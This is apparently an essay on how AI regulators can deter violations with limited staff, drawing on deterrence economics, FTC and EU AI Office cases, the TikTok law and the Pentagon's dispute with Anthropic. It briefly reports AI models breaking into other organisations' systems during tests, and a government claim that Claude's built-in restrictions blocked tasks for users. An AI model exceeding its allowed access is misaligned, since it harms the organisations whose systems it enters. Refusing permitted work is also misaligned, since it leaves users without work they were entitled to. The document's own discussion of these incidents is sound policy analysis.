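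Closer supervision can improve conduct as well as paperwork. Under closer supervision, Indonesian firms declared more business and paid more tax, and researchers could confirm this because the treasury recorded each payment. An AI regulator would need its own measure of conduct. It could test a random sample of models and compare the results with the developers' reports, or track how often a risk assessment leads a company to delay or change a release.

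## Deterring many firms with a few cases

Indonesia collected more tax from its large firms by assigning more officials to each of them. A regulator without the staff to do this has to rely on general deterrence, hoping that companies it never investigates will comply because of what happened to others. With the same staff and fines, ten cases a year can keep a hundred companies compliant or achieve almost nothing, depending on how the regulator chooses its targets and what companies expect of one another.

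### The price of breaking a rule

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, analysed offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the likely punishment. For a firm that cares only about money, this gives a simple rule:

comply if *p* × *F* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a violation ends in a paid penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty and *c* is the cost of complying.

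Suppose 100 companies must each carry out a yearly risk assessment that costs €1 million. The regulator can complete ten cases a year, and each ends in a €5 million fine. If all 100 companies skip the assessment, each has a 10% chance of a fine and expects to lose €0.5 million. That is half the cost of complying, so the violations continue.

One remedy is a larger fine. At €11 million, the expected loss would be €1.1 million, so complying would be cheaper than breaking the rule, even without extra investigators. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and courts may be reluctant to uphold a huge fine for a missing document. The legal maximum is unlikely to be too low to deter the largest AI developers. If complying with the AI Act cost Alphabet €10 million a year, a little over a 0.1% chance of a €9 billion fine would outweigh that cost. But Alphabet's managers presumably don't expect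 the maximum for an ordinary violation, so deterrence depends on how large a fine they think the Commission would impose.

Firms also have reasons other than fines to comply. An investigation takes up managers' time and can frighten customers, and some managers obey the law because it is the law. These reasons make compliance more likely than the formula suggests, though it is hard to say by how much.

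### Two stable outcomes

The chance of a fine also depends on how many other companies break the rule. If the regulator can recognise violators and brings all ten cases against them, each of the *V* violators expects to lose €50 million ÷ *V*, up to the full €5 million.

| Companies violating | Chance of a fine for each | Expected fine | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | €0.5 million | Violate |
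| 80 | 12.5% | €0.63 million | Violate |
| 50 | 20% | €1 million | Either |
| 40 | 25% | €1.25 million | Comply |
| 10 or fewer | 100% | €5 million | Comply |

The tipping point is 50 violators. If 60 companies violate, each faces an expected fine of about €0.83 million, which is less than the cost of complying. Some compliant companies will then start violating, which lowers the expected fine further, until all 100 violate. If only 40 violate, the expected fine exceeds the cost of complying, and the number of violators shrinks towards zero. Both extremes are stable, because no company gains by complying alone when all the others violate, and a lone violator is certain to pay €5 million.

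A temporary increase in enforcement can therefore have a lasting effect. If the regulator had enough money for 25 cases in one year, violating would cost each company an expected €1.25 million even if all 100 were violating, so complying would be cheaper. The next year, the budget could fall back to ten cases and violations would stay low, provided companies expected one another to keep complying. Conversely, if a hiring freeze let the number of violators rise above 50, the usual ten cases would no longer be enough to bring it down.

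All this depends on the regulator knowing who the violators are. If violations are hidden and officials pick ten of the 100 companies at random, each company has a 10% chance of being investigated, whatever the others do. The expected fine stays at €0.5 million even for a lone violator, so there is no tipping point, and a year with 25 investigations would deter companies only for that year. Violations of many AI duties are closer to this hidden case, although whistleblowers and reported incidents can give officials some idea of where to look.

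### A public order of priority

The regulator in the example could escape the bad outcome without more money by publishing a list of the 100 companies and promising to pursue the first ten violators on it. The top ten companies would then face a certain €5 million fine for violating, whatever anyone else did, so they would comply. Companies 11 to 20 could work out that this would put them first in line, so they would comply too. The same reasoning would apply down to company 100, and the regulator would end up fining nobody.

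The promise works because a company near the front of the queue faces a certain penalty for a violation instead of a one-in-ten risk. But it deters companies further back only if they expect those ahead of them to comply. If the first ten violated anyway, perhaps because they were rich enough not to care about a €5 million fine, they would use up all ten cases every year and the other 90 would be safe. A regulator should therefore put the companies most likely to respond to the threat near the front. This may conflict with putting the most dangerous ones there, since the developers of the most capable AI models are also among those best able to afford a fine and fight it in court.

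Henrik Lando and Steven Shavell (2004) make a simpler case for concentration in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*. When enforcement spread evenly is too thin to deter anyone, an authority can do better by focusing on part of the population and leaving the rest alone. In the example, the regulator could announce that it will limit its investigations to 49 named companies. Each would then face a 10-in-49 chance of an investigation and an expected fine of about €1.02 million, just enough to make complying worthwhile. The other 51 would keep violating, but spreading investigations evenly would deter none of the 100.

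Focused enforcement has an advantage over a ranked list when violations are hidden. Officials can move down a ranked list only if they know that the companies above are complying. If they can learn this only through a full investigation, the first ten companies will take up the whole year. Officials who investigate at random within a group of 49 don't need to know which companies are complying, but their investigators must reliably find violations. If investigators missed violations half the time, the group would have to shrink to 24 companies.

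The obvious objection is that it is unfair to let 51 companies ignore a rule that binds their competitors. One answer is to change the targets from time to time. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that police with limited resources may do best by picking a group at random for intense checks, even when its members are no more likely to offend than anyone else. Suppose there are two equally dangerous roads and enough patrols to make drivers slow down on only one. Splitting the patrols might slow nobody. If the police choose one road each day and announce it in advance, drivers on that road will slow down. The announcement helps prevent speeding, whereas a secret crackdown would mostly catch people who had already sped. Eeckhout and colleagues found support for their theory in data on speed checks by the Belgian police.

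A city could rotate its checks on hiring software in the same way, covering banks one year and retailers the next. Companies outside the current target group might skip their annual audit, but they would have to do one when their turn came. Rotation is riskier when applied to developers of advanced models. A company that skipped a safety test in an off year might already have released the model, and a crackdown the following year couldn't undo the release.

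*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Samuel Kapon, Lucia Del Carpio and Sylvain Chassang, 2024) describes a form of ranked enforcement that raised collections in a trial with 13,432 property taxpayers in a district of Lima. The district had too little capacity to pursue every unpaid bill, so the researchers ranked taxpayers by how much money it could expect to collect per unit of effort, and sent threats in batches small enough for the district to carry them out. When people paid, the district used the effort set aside for them to threaten the next batch.

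A taxpayer far down the published list would have had to predict how everyone above them would behave, and few people reason that way about a tax bill. The batches in the experiment avoided this problem because taxpayers needed to believe only the threat addressed to them.

Property tax also suits the method unusually well. The district can see from its own accounts who hasn't paid, it has the legal power to collect the debt, and the property can't be moved abroad. To use ranked enforcement for an AI duty, a regulator would likewise need to see violations and be able to collect fines or impose another sanction that matters to companies, and companies would have to believe it would act. For a foreign developer with few assets in Europe, a ban on selling the model in the EU may be a more credible threat than a fine. A ban would be less effective against a developer that lets anyone download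 its models, since the copies already downloaded would keep working.

### Paper mills and workplace safety

The example assumes that companies learn from what happens to others. There is good evidence that they do, at least for pollution and workplace safety. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined.

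Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. When a regulator fines one mill, every mill in the state sees that it is willing to impose fines. Milder measures that cost mills no money had no detectable effect on compliance, so companies apparently responded much more to the regulator's use of fines than to its warnings.

These mills were easier to supervise than AI developers because they regularly measured and reported what they discharged into rivers. A regulator could find violations by comparing each mill's own figures with its permit. The effect may also be smaller than it appears, because regulators tend to impose fines after a bad period, and some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

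Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) uses a cleaner comparison. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety law, began issuing press releases about inspections that led to penalties above a cut-off of about $40,000. Employers just above and just below the cut-off had usually behaved much alike, but the agency issued press releases only about those above it. By comparing what happened around the two groups, Johnson could separate the effect of publicity from that of the violation itself.

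Other workplaces became substantially safer after a press release, with fewer violations and injuries. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. His evidence suggests that employers were partly worried about how their own workers would react. AI developers compete hard for skilled staff, so they might worry about this too, but it is uncertain whether bad publicity about safety would lead many employees to leave.

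A press release about a penalty deters other firms by naming the violator and describing the violation. A manager who reads that a nearby factory was fined for unguarded machinery knows which machines to check. The manager would learn much less from an announcement that a regulator had contacted several unnamed companies.

Research on AI companies offers little comparable evidence. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies and recommended that policymakers use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to encourage companies to build the staff and skills for responsible AI work. This suggests that companies may prepare before any regulator acts. But 106 of the studies relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. Interviews can show that managers talk about coming rules, but they are poor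 evidence of what those managers would have done without the rules, let alone of how a fine against a competitor would change their plans.

### The 2024 sweep against deceptive AI claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, tried to deter deceptive AI advertising with a handful of cases. On 25 September 2024 it announced five of them under the name Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Three other cases were against businesses that promised customers easy income from online shops, supposedly with the help of AI. The fifth was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed but false customer reviews.

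The FTC told other companies that using AI did not exempt them from existing law. A company that says its software performs like a lawyer needs evidence, just as it would for a claim about a vitamin pill. Advertising claims were a sensible subject for a few cases meant as examples because they are public. Officials can read a claim on a company's website and ask for the evidence without waiting for a complaint or gaining access to the company's computers. Any company making a similar claim could therefore expect the FTC to find it.

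DoNotPay agreed to pay only $193,000 and to warn some of its past subscribers about the limits of the service. In most cases the FTC can't impose a civil penalty the first time a company deceives its customers, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering customers' money through the courts. A company that expected to earn several million dollars from an exaggerated claim could see DoNotPay's settlement and decide to take the risk. Companies already under an FTC order face a stronger deterrent, because each later violation can cost them more than $50,000, but that threat doesn't apply to companies the FTC hasn't yet caught.

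The cases against online-shop schemes probably deterred ordinary software companies even less. The FTC said that one of those businesses had taken at least $25 million from its customers. An honest company with a careless marketing department could reasonably think it had little in common with such a business. DoNotPay's business was more like theirs, so ordinary software companies could probably learn more from that case, despite the small payment.

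The FTC continued to bring cases of this kind after its leadership changed in 2025. That April, it announced a settlement with Workado, which had claimed 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, though independent testing had found 53%. But the FTC later set aside its order against Rytr, so companies that make tools capable of misuse can no longer take much guidance from that case. Nobody has a good measure of whether companies toned down their claims in response to the sweep. To find out, researchers could use advertisements saved in web archives to compare companies whose claims resembled DoNotPay's with those whose claims did not.

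### An Italian fine that a court annulled

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI earlier than most regulators and fined it more. At the end of March 2023 it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. Service resumed about four weeks later, after OpenAI told users more about how it used their data, let them object to its use for training, and asked new Italian users for their date of birth.

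The fine came much later, in December 2024, when the Garante announced that OpenAI had to pay €15 million. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing an adequate legal basis, told people too little about this, failed to report a data breach and had no proper age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, and challenged it in court. In March 2026, three years after the original order, a court in Rome annulled the fine.

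The order and the fine seem to have affected OpenAI very differently. The order shut the company out of the whole Italian market at once, and OpenAI changed its product within weeks. By the time the Garante issued the fine, ChatGPT had changed many times, and the Garante had passed its file to the Irish data protection authority because OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Dublin. Other developers could conclude that an Italian suspension was a serious threat. They could learn less about their future risk from the fine, since a company based in Ireland would mainly answer to the Irish authority.

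The annulment probably weakened the fine's remaining effect. Companies use the outcomes of past cases to estimate *p*, which includes the chance that a court upholds the fine. If the 100 companies in the example came to expect courts to annul half of all fines, the tipping point would fall from 50 violators to 25. An industry with 30 violators, which had been moving towards full compliance, would move away from it, even though the regulator was working as hard as before.

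The effect of a lost case depends on why the regulator lost. If a court finds that officials missed a deadline or wrote a poor decision, a better-prepared regulator can still win the next case. If the court rules that the law does not cover the conduct, every company in the industry may continue it. The regulator would then have been better off leaving the question open, because a company that is unsure about the law has some reason to comply. Fighting a case is a burden even for a company that wins. OpenAI had to pay for lawyers and spent more than a year with the fine unresolved, which a small developer might have found harder to bear.

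### The AI Office's first information requests

Reports differ on when the AI Office took its first enforcement step and how many companies it involved. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives the most specific date, 24 August. Later news reports describe announcements of the same step. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* carried an interview with Virkkunen on 26 August, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission commented again on 1 September.

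A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euractiv applied that figure only to questions about copyright, and wrote that an unspecified number of the most advanced developers had received questions about safety. The two accounts are compatible if those developers were among the more than 30 companies. They probably were, because Mätzler describes the safety questions as additional ones for providers of models with systemic risk.

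The copyright requests come close to the ranked enforcement that theory recommends. Model providers must publish a summary of their training data, and anyone can check whether a company has done so, though a published summary can omit the most important details. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions about copyright. Other companies could easily see how to avoid being contacted next. It also helped that there were few enough violators for the Office to contact all of them at once.

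The safety questions are harder to interpret. They covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and how developers monitor the use of their models. Virkkunen said some providers hadn't received them because the Commission had already been in close contact with those companies. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, cites a news agency report that the requests went mainly to companies without such contact. By mid-September the Commission hadn't said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request, even though their models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer.

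This approach rewards companies that talk to the regulator early, which saves time for a small office. But it may also have suggested that a company could avoid a formal request after a serious incident by staying in touch. If so, that impression lasted only a few weeks. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said of the companies involved, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order", and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, says the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

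A company that volunteers documents can choose what to include, but once it answers a formal request, the Commission can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the model itself breaks no rule. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, refusing a request is itself grounds for a fine. Euractiv reports that the Commission sends a further request before it fines a company for not responding.

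For now, other companies have learned more about what interests the Commission than about what it will punish. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, described the Office as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, but AFP calls such requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. The Commission had apparently announced no fine under these powers by early December. The example of the paper mills suggests that requests and warnings alone may do little to improve compliance among companies that haven't received them. The Commission kept the names of the August recipients secret, so the requests lacked the publicity that made Johnson's press releases effective.

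Some developers may nevertheless have become more open. Soares reports that on 18 September, a week after the Commission's warning, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The warning may have prompted this disclosure, but Google could equally have been responding to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already disclosed similar incidents, or to journalists, who were looking for more.

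A first fine could take years. The Commission normally has to hold a structured dialogue with a company before ordering it to change or withdraw a model. Cornelißen explains that the company can use the dialogue to offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. This could fix a problem faster than a court case would. Other developers would learn something from the commitments if the Commission published them, but if it settled privately, they would not know what penalty to expect for a violation.

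The Commission has also proposed giving itself longer to impose fines. The normal limit is five years, but under a draft described by Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. This would make it harder for a company to escape a fine by dragging out a case, but a late fine would still deter less than a prompt one. A company that could earn 10% a year on its money would value a €5 million fine due in ten years at about €1.9 million today. If every fine in the example took that long, the tipping point would fall from 50 violators to 19. The fine might matter even less to managers who expect to have left by then.

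Which case the Commission brings first will matter more than how big the case is. A fine over the summer's break-ins would punish conduct that everyone agrees was serious, and other developers would almost certainly notice. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests on unreleased models. If the Commission brought this case first and lost on that question, every developer would learn that much of its internal testing was beyond the Office's reach, at least until lawmakers changed the Act. A win would settle the question in the Commission's favour, and for a duty this important the risk may be worth taking eventually.

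A company that gave a misleading answer to a formal request would make a safer first target. The Commission would have to show that the answer contradicted the company's own records, which is much easier than proving that its safety testing was inadequate. It would still need to obtain those records, through a whistleblower or by inspecting the model and its documentation. Other developers would learn little from a fine for a misleading answer about how much testing is enough, but they would have a reason to be truthful about the testing they had done.

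## Enforcement used for political ends

Officials may choose cases to help an ally or punish a critic rather than to deter violations. This is easiest when a rule leaves almost every company exposed to enforcement, because officials then always have a legal reason to act.

### A rule that nearly everyone breaks

In 1880 San Francisco banned laundries in wooden buildings unless the city's board of supervisors gave permission. About 310 of the 320 laundries were in wooden buildings. The board gave permission to all but one of roughly 80 applicants who weren't Chinese and refused about 200 who were. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the US Supreme Court found this unequal treatment unconstitutional, although the ordinance never mentioned nationality and the supervisors could have cited the risk of fire in every refusal.

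Vague terms can give officials the same power. Suppose complying with an AI safety rule costs a company €1 million a year, officials investigate 30% of companies, and the fine is €5 million. A company that ignores the rule expects to lose €1.5 million, so complying is cheaper if the terms are clear. But if the rule only requires "adequate" testing, investigators might find fault with 60% of the companies they investigate that tried to comply. Complying then costs €1 million plus an expected fine of €0.9 million (0.3 × 0.6 × €5 million), compared with €1.5 million for ignoring the rule. Complying becomes the more expensive choice once investigators can fault more than a third of these companies.

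A company might also spend money on political favour, for instance by hiring a minister's former adviser or opening an office in a politically important constituency. Suppose this costs €0.4 million and cuts its chance of being investigated from 30% to 5%.

| What the company does | Expected cost if the rule is clear | Expected cost if the rule is vague |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rule | €1.5 million | €1.5 million |
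| Complies | €1 million | €1.9 million |
| Ignores the rule and buys favour | €0.65 million | €0.65 million |

Clearer wording makes compliance cheaper in this example, but favour is cheaper still because it shifts investigations onto other companies. If officials complete 30 cases a year among 100 companies, and 50 of those companies have bought favour, the other 50 face a 55% chance of an investigation. They would have a strong reason to comply with the clear rule. Under the vague rule, complying would cost them about €2.65 million and violating €2.75 million, so they would gain little by complying and a great deal by buying favour themselves.

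Believing that the government's friends face less enforcement is enough to make companies seek political favour, even if officials threaten no one. But relying on that favour is risky, since a company's protector can lose office and the next government may treat the friendship as a reason to investigate.

### Inspectors and their allies in Argentina

Political influence can also help the people a law is meant to protect. The political scientist Matthew Amengual notes in *Politicized Enforcement in Argentina* that violations of labour and environmental rules are more common than compliance in much of the world. Reformers usually recommend a professional inspectorate that politicians can't interfere with. In his earlier thesis, *Enforcement without autonomy*, Amengual asked how a state without such an inspectorate can enforce these rules.

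Amengual found that Argentine inspectors could enforce rules despite political interference when they had some resources of their own and links to organised groups outside government. For example, a union that hears from its members about an unsafe building site can tell the inspectors, help them reach the site and protest if a politician tries to stop them. In *Pathways to Enforcement*, Amengual looks for ways to build on such links where the state is weak. But workers without a strong union get less protection, as in the brickyards of Córdoba.

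Amengual uses "politicised" for enforcement that depends on political pressure and alliances. The term covers more than choosing targets to reward friends or punish critics. For example, a union applies political pressure when it reports a dangerous site, even though that site may be the most dangerous in the city.

Less encouragingly, the economist Lucas Ronconi found that professional bureaucracies are more likely to enforce labour standards, and that politicised ones spend too little on inspection. Elected officials tend to think about the next election, while the benefits of enforcement take years to appear. The two accounts are compatible, because Amengual mostly explains where a weak inspectorate directs its effort and Ronconi explains why politicians leave it weak.

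An AI regulator that relied on allies would probably hear most from well-organised groups. Publishers and musicians have associations that can tell it which developers used their work without permission. The people an unsafe model might harm in the future have no such association, so a regulator that followed outside pressure could spend much of its time on copyright and little on biological risks.

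### What US law lets officials leave undone

American courts rarely force officials to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal. The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide how to use its limited staff, and that it doesn't coerce anyone when it declines to act. Congress can override this presumption by giving the agency guidelines to follow. The Court left open whether judges could review a general policy of non-enforcement so extreme that the agency had abandoned its duties.

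Before a court considers whether enforcement was political, the plaintiff has to show a right to sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana argued that the Biden administration was arresting fewer immigrants than the law required. Eight of the nine justices rejected the lawsuit, and five of them relied on the principle that nobody has a legal interest in whether someone else is prosecuted. The same principle would make it hard for a citizen to sue a regulator for sparing an AI company.

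The opposite complaint, that officials singled someone out, is difficult to prove. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants in Los Angeles pointed out that the defendant was black in all 24 crack cocaine cases the public defender's office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court said they couldn't see the prosecutors' files until they produced some evidence that officials could have prosecuted similar people of another race and didn't. An AI company would have the same difficulty, because the best evidence of how a regulator treated the company's competitors is likely to be in the regulator's files, and a court wouldn't let the company see those files until it had produced some evidence of that kind.

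The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Take Care Clause and Executive Discretion in the Enforcement of Law*, courts have treated this clause both as a duty to carry out Congress's commands and as a source of presidential control over enforcement. The law professor Zachary Price (2014) tries to draw a line between the two in *Enforcement Discretion and Executive Duty*. He accepts that officials must set priorities and can show mercy in individual cases. But he argues that presidents, unlike English kings, cannot suspend a statute or excuse violations in advance.

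Suppose a regulator announces that it will investigate the largest AI developers first. A small developer faces less risk, but skipping a safety test is still illegal and could lead to a fine. If the regulator instead promises that small developers may skip the test until next year, it has in effect rewritten the law. But if the regulator sets only a priority and never gets around to investigating small developers, the result can look much like a promise to leave them alone.

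In *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2016), Price argues that courts stay out of disputes over presidential non-enforcement because they are poorly suited to resolving them, not because presidents have a right to ignore statutes. A president can therefore act unlawfully by not enforcing a law even if no court will say so, and Congress and voters have to respond. Price doubted that presidents would show much restraint. In *The Enforcement Mess* (2020), he predicted that the pressure to use non-enforcement as a policy tool would remain intense.

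### The TikTok law

In 2024 Congress required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025. If it did not, American app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving the app. Lawmakers worried that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence the algorithm that decides which videos people see. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok briefly disappeared from American app stores.

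On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok ban for 75 days. The White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* lists three further delays, the last of which ran until 16 December. The four orders together covered 330 days. According to Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn’t*, the law allowed only one 90-day extension, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was under way.

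Companies that kept TikTok running could be fined up to $5,000 per user, as the journalist Charlie Savage explained. For 100 million users, that would be $500 billion. Trump therefore had the attorney general tell the companies in writing that they had broken no law, even in the period before his order. Apple and Google restored the app in February.

The government based its position on the president's constitutional powers. Attorney General Pamela Bondi (2025) told Google in April that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's duties in national security and foreign affairs. The administration could also argue that it achieved what Congress wanted. In September 2025 Trump approved a deal for a new joint venture to run the American app. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee, Oracle, an American company, would store sensitive user data under the deal,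 and the government had concluded that this structure satisfied the law.

Legal critics found the delays much harder to defend than the deal. *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban*, published in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, reported that it was hard to find any serious defence of the delays' lawfulness and quoted a scholar who called them "blatantly unlawful". By Price's test, the delays are a strong example of suspension. Trump excused specific companies in advance, and a shortage of staff wasn't the reason, since officials almost certainly knew that one of the country's most popular apps was still running.

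Masnick, Bode and Gellis also object to the deal in *bytedance*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt. They note that ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake. The law treats a company as foreign-controlled at 20%. Masnick also alleges that the president handed control to his friends. The choice of buyers raises a fair question about motive, but investors willing to spend billions on a politically sensitive app were always likely to be on good terms with the government.

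The new owners took over in January 2026, so the law no longer threatens the app, although critics still dispute whether ByteDance has really given it up. Apple, Google and Oracle may still face some risk for the preceding year, because the usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years and a future attorney general might decide that Bondi's letters were invalid. The letters purported to give up the government's claims permanently. If they were valid, the companies received something closer to a pardon than to forbearance, because a government can revoke forbearance. If they were invalid, the companies spent a year relying on the president's goodwill and risked enormous fines if they lost it.

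The administration did enforce some laws against TikTok. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that TikTok would pay up to $400 million to settle a children's privacy case. But a month later the department asked a judge to end a 2019 settlement with TikTok's predecessor over the data of children under 13. The judge refused because the department had not explained why the settlement should end, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

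### The reversal on Rytr

The case against Rytr was the most disputed of the five in the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 sweep. The FTC accused the company of giving customers the means to deceive shoppers, because its software could write reviews containing claims the customer had never entered. Rytr agreed to stop selling any service dedicated to writing reviews, but paid no fine.

In December 2025, under new leadership, the Commission set this order aside. It said that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. In its view, a tool isn't illegal merely because someone could misuse it. Five months earlier, in its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the Commission to review past orders for such burdens.

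Supporters of the original case thought misuse was likely enough to justify it. Reviews by people who never bought the product are useless to shoppers, and some of Rytr's customers had generated thousands of them. Critics of the reversal can also point to the Commission's loss of independence. Congress designed it to have members from both parties, but Trump had dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025.

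Even so, this is weak evidence of political favouritism. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the Commission when it dropped the order, had voted against the case in September 2024, before the presidential election, on much the same legal grounds. Rytr was a small company with no obvious influence in Washington, and the Commission kept bringing cases against other deceptive AI claims. The reversal looks more like a policy change that voters might have expected from a new government.

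A policy change can still benefit an industry that lobbied for it. But an outsider would need evidence that the lobbying changed the decision, and Ferguson's earlier dissent makes that influence harder to show. The order still has no effect in late 2026. Rytr had no reason to appeal a decision in its favour, and the shoppers who might have read false reviews were never parties to the case.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

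The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, was over a contract term, not an AI rule. The government wanted the term as a customer, and it used its procurement powers when Anthropic refused. The dispute is still informative because two courts examined whether officials had punished an AI company for its views, and they reached opposite conclusions.

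According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

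On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

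The government argued that the military couldn't depend on a supplier that might withhold its product during an operation. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued that a company can refuse to sell to the military but can't expect a "private veto" over lawful operations once its product is part of military systems.

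Anthropic replied that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it. The appeals court accepted that there was no remote switch but considered this only a partial answer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department would need new versions, and Anthropic would decide how to train them.

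Judge Rita Lin, in California, thought the government's stated fear, that Anthropic might sabotage military software, was not its real reason for punishing the company. The government's full rationale was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. It said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic dealt with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, the official who wrote it emailed Amodei about a contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Lin saw this as inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. On 27 August she ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

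Less than a month later, the appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one. Katsas drew a different conclusion about motive from the same events, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on military AI for years, and during that time the department had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. The department acted only when negotiations failed, which in his view showed that it objected to Anthropic's refusal to accept the term. Lin had considered this argument and found that the department began describing Anthropic as a risk only once the dispute became public.

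The courts also applied different laws. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a military system, while the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product. Katsas read the second law to include a company that openly restricts its own product with good intentions. On that reading, many software suppliers could qualify, since most control what their products do.

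In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier in that position might well decide that a good relationship with the secretary matters more than a careful contract. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had already contacted the company with concerns about the designation.

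Lin set aside one designation, but the other still excludes Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. Emil Michael, who wrote the March memorandum, said after Lin's ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the appeals court's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

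The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and a rehearing might not change the result.

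### Campaigns and leniency in China

The Chinese government openly tells its regulators to serve the Communist Party's goals, and companies have little chance of beating those regulators in court. Favouring domestic AI companies is therefore official policy in China, and evidence of it does not reveal a hidden motive as it might in the United States.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, does much of its enforcement through short campaigns. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Officials first targeted products, such as unregistered chatbots and apps that undress people in photographs, and then content, including AI-generated rumours and impersonation. By June the agency had reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and the removal of about 960,000 pieces of content. These figures don't show whether misuse fell.

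Like the announced crackdowns that Eeckhout and colleagues analysed, these campaigns concentrate limited staff and warn companies in advance. But a company that stops an illegal practice for three months can resume it when officials move to another subject. Local officials who must report results may also pursue violations that are quick to find rather than those that do the most harm.

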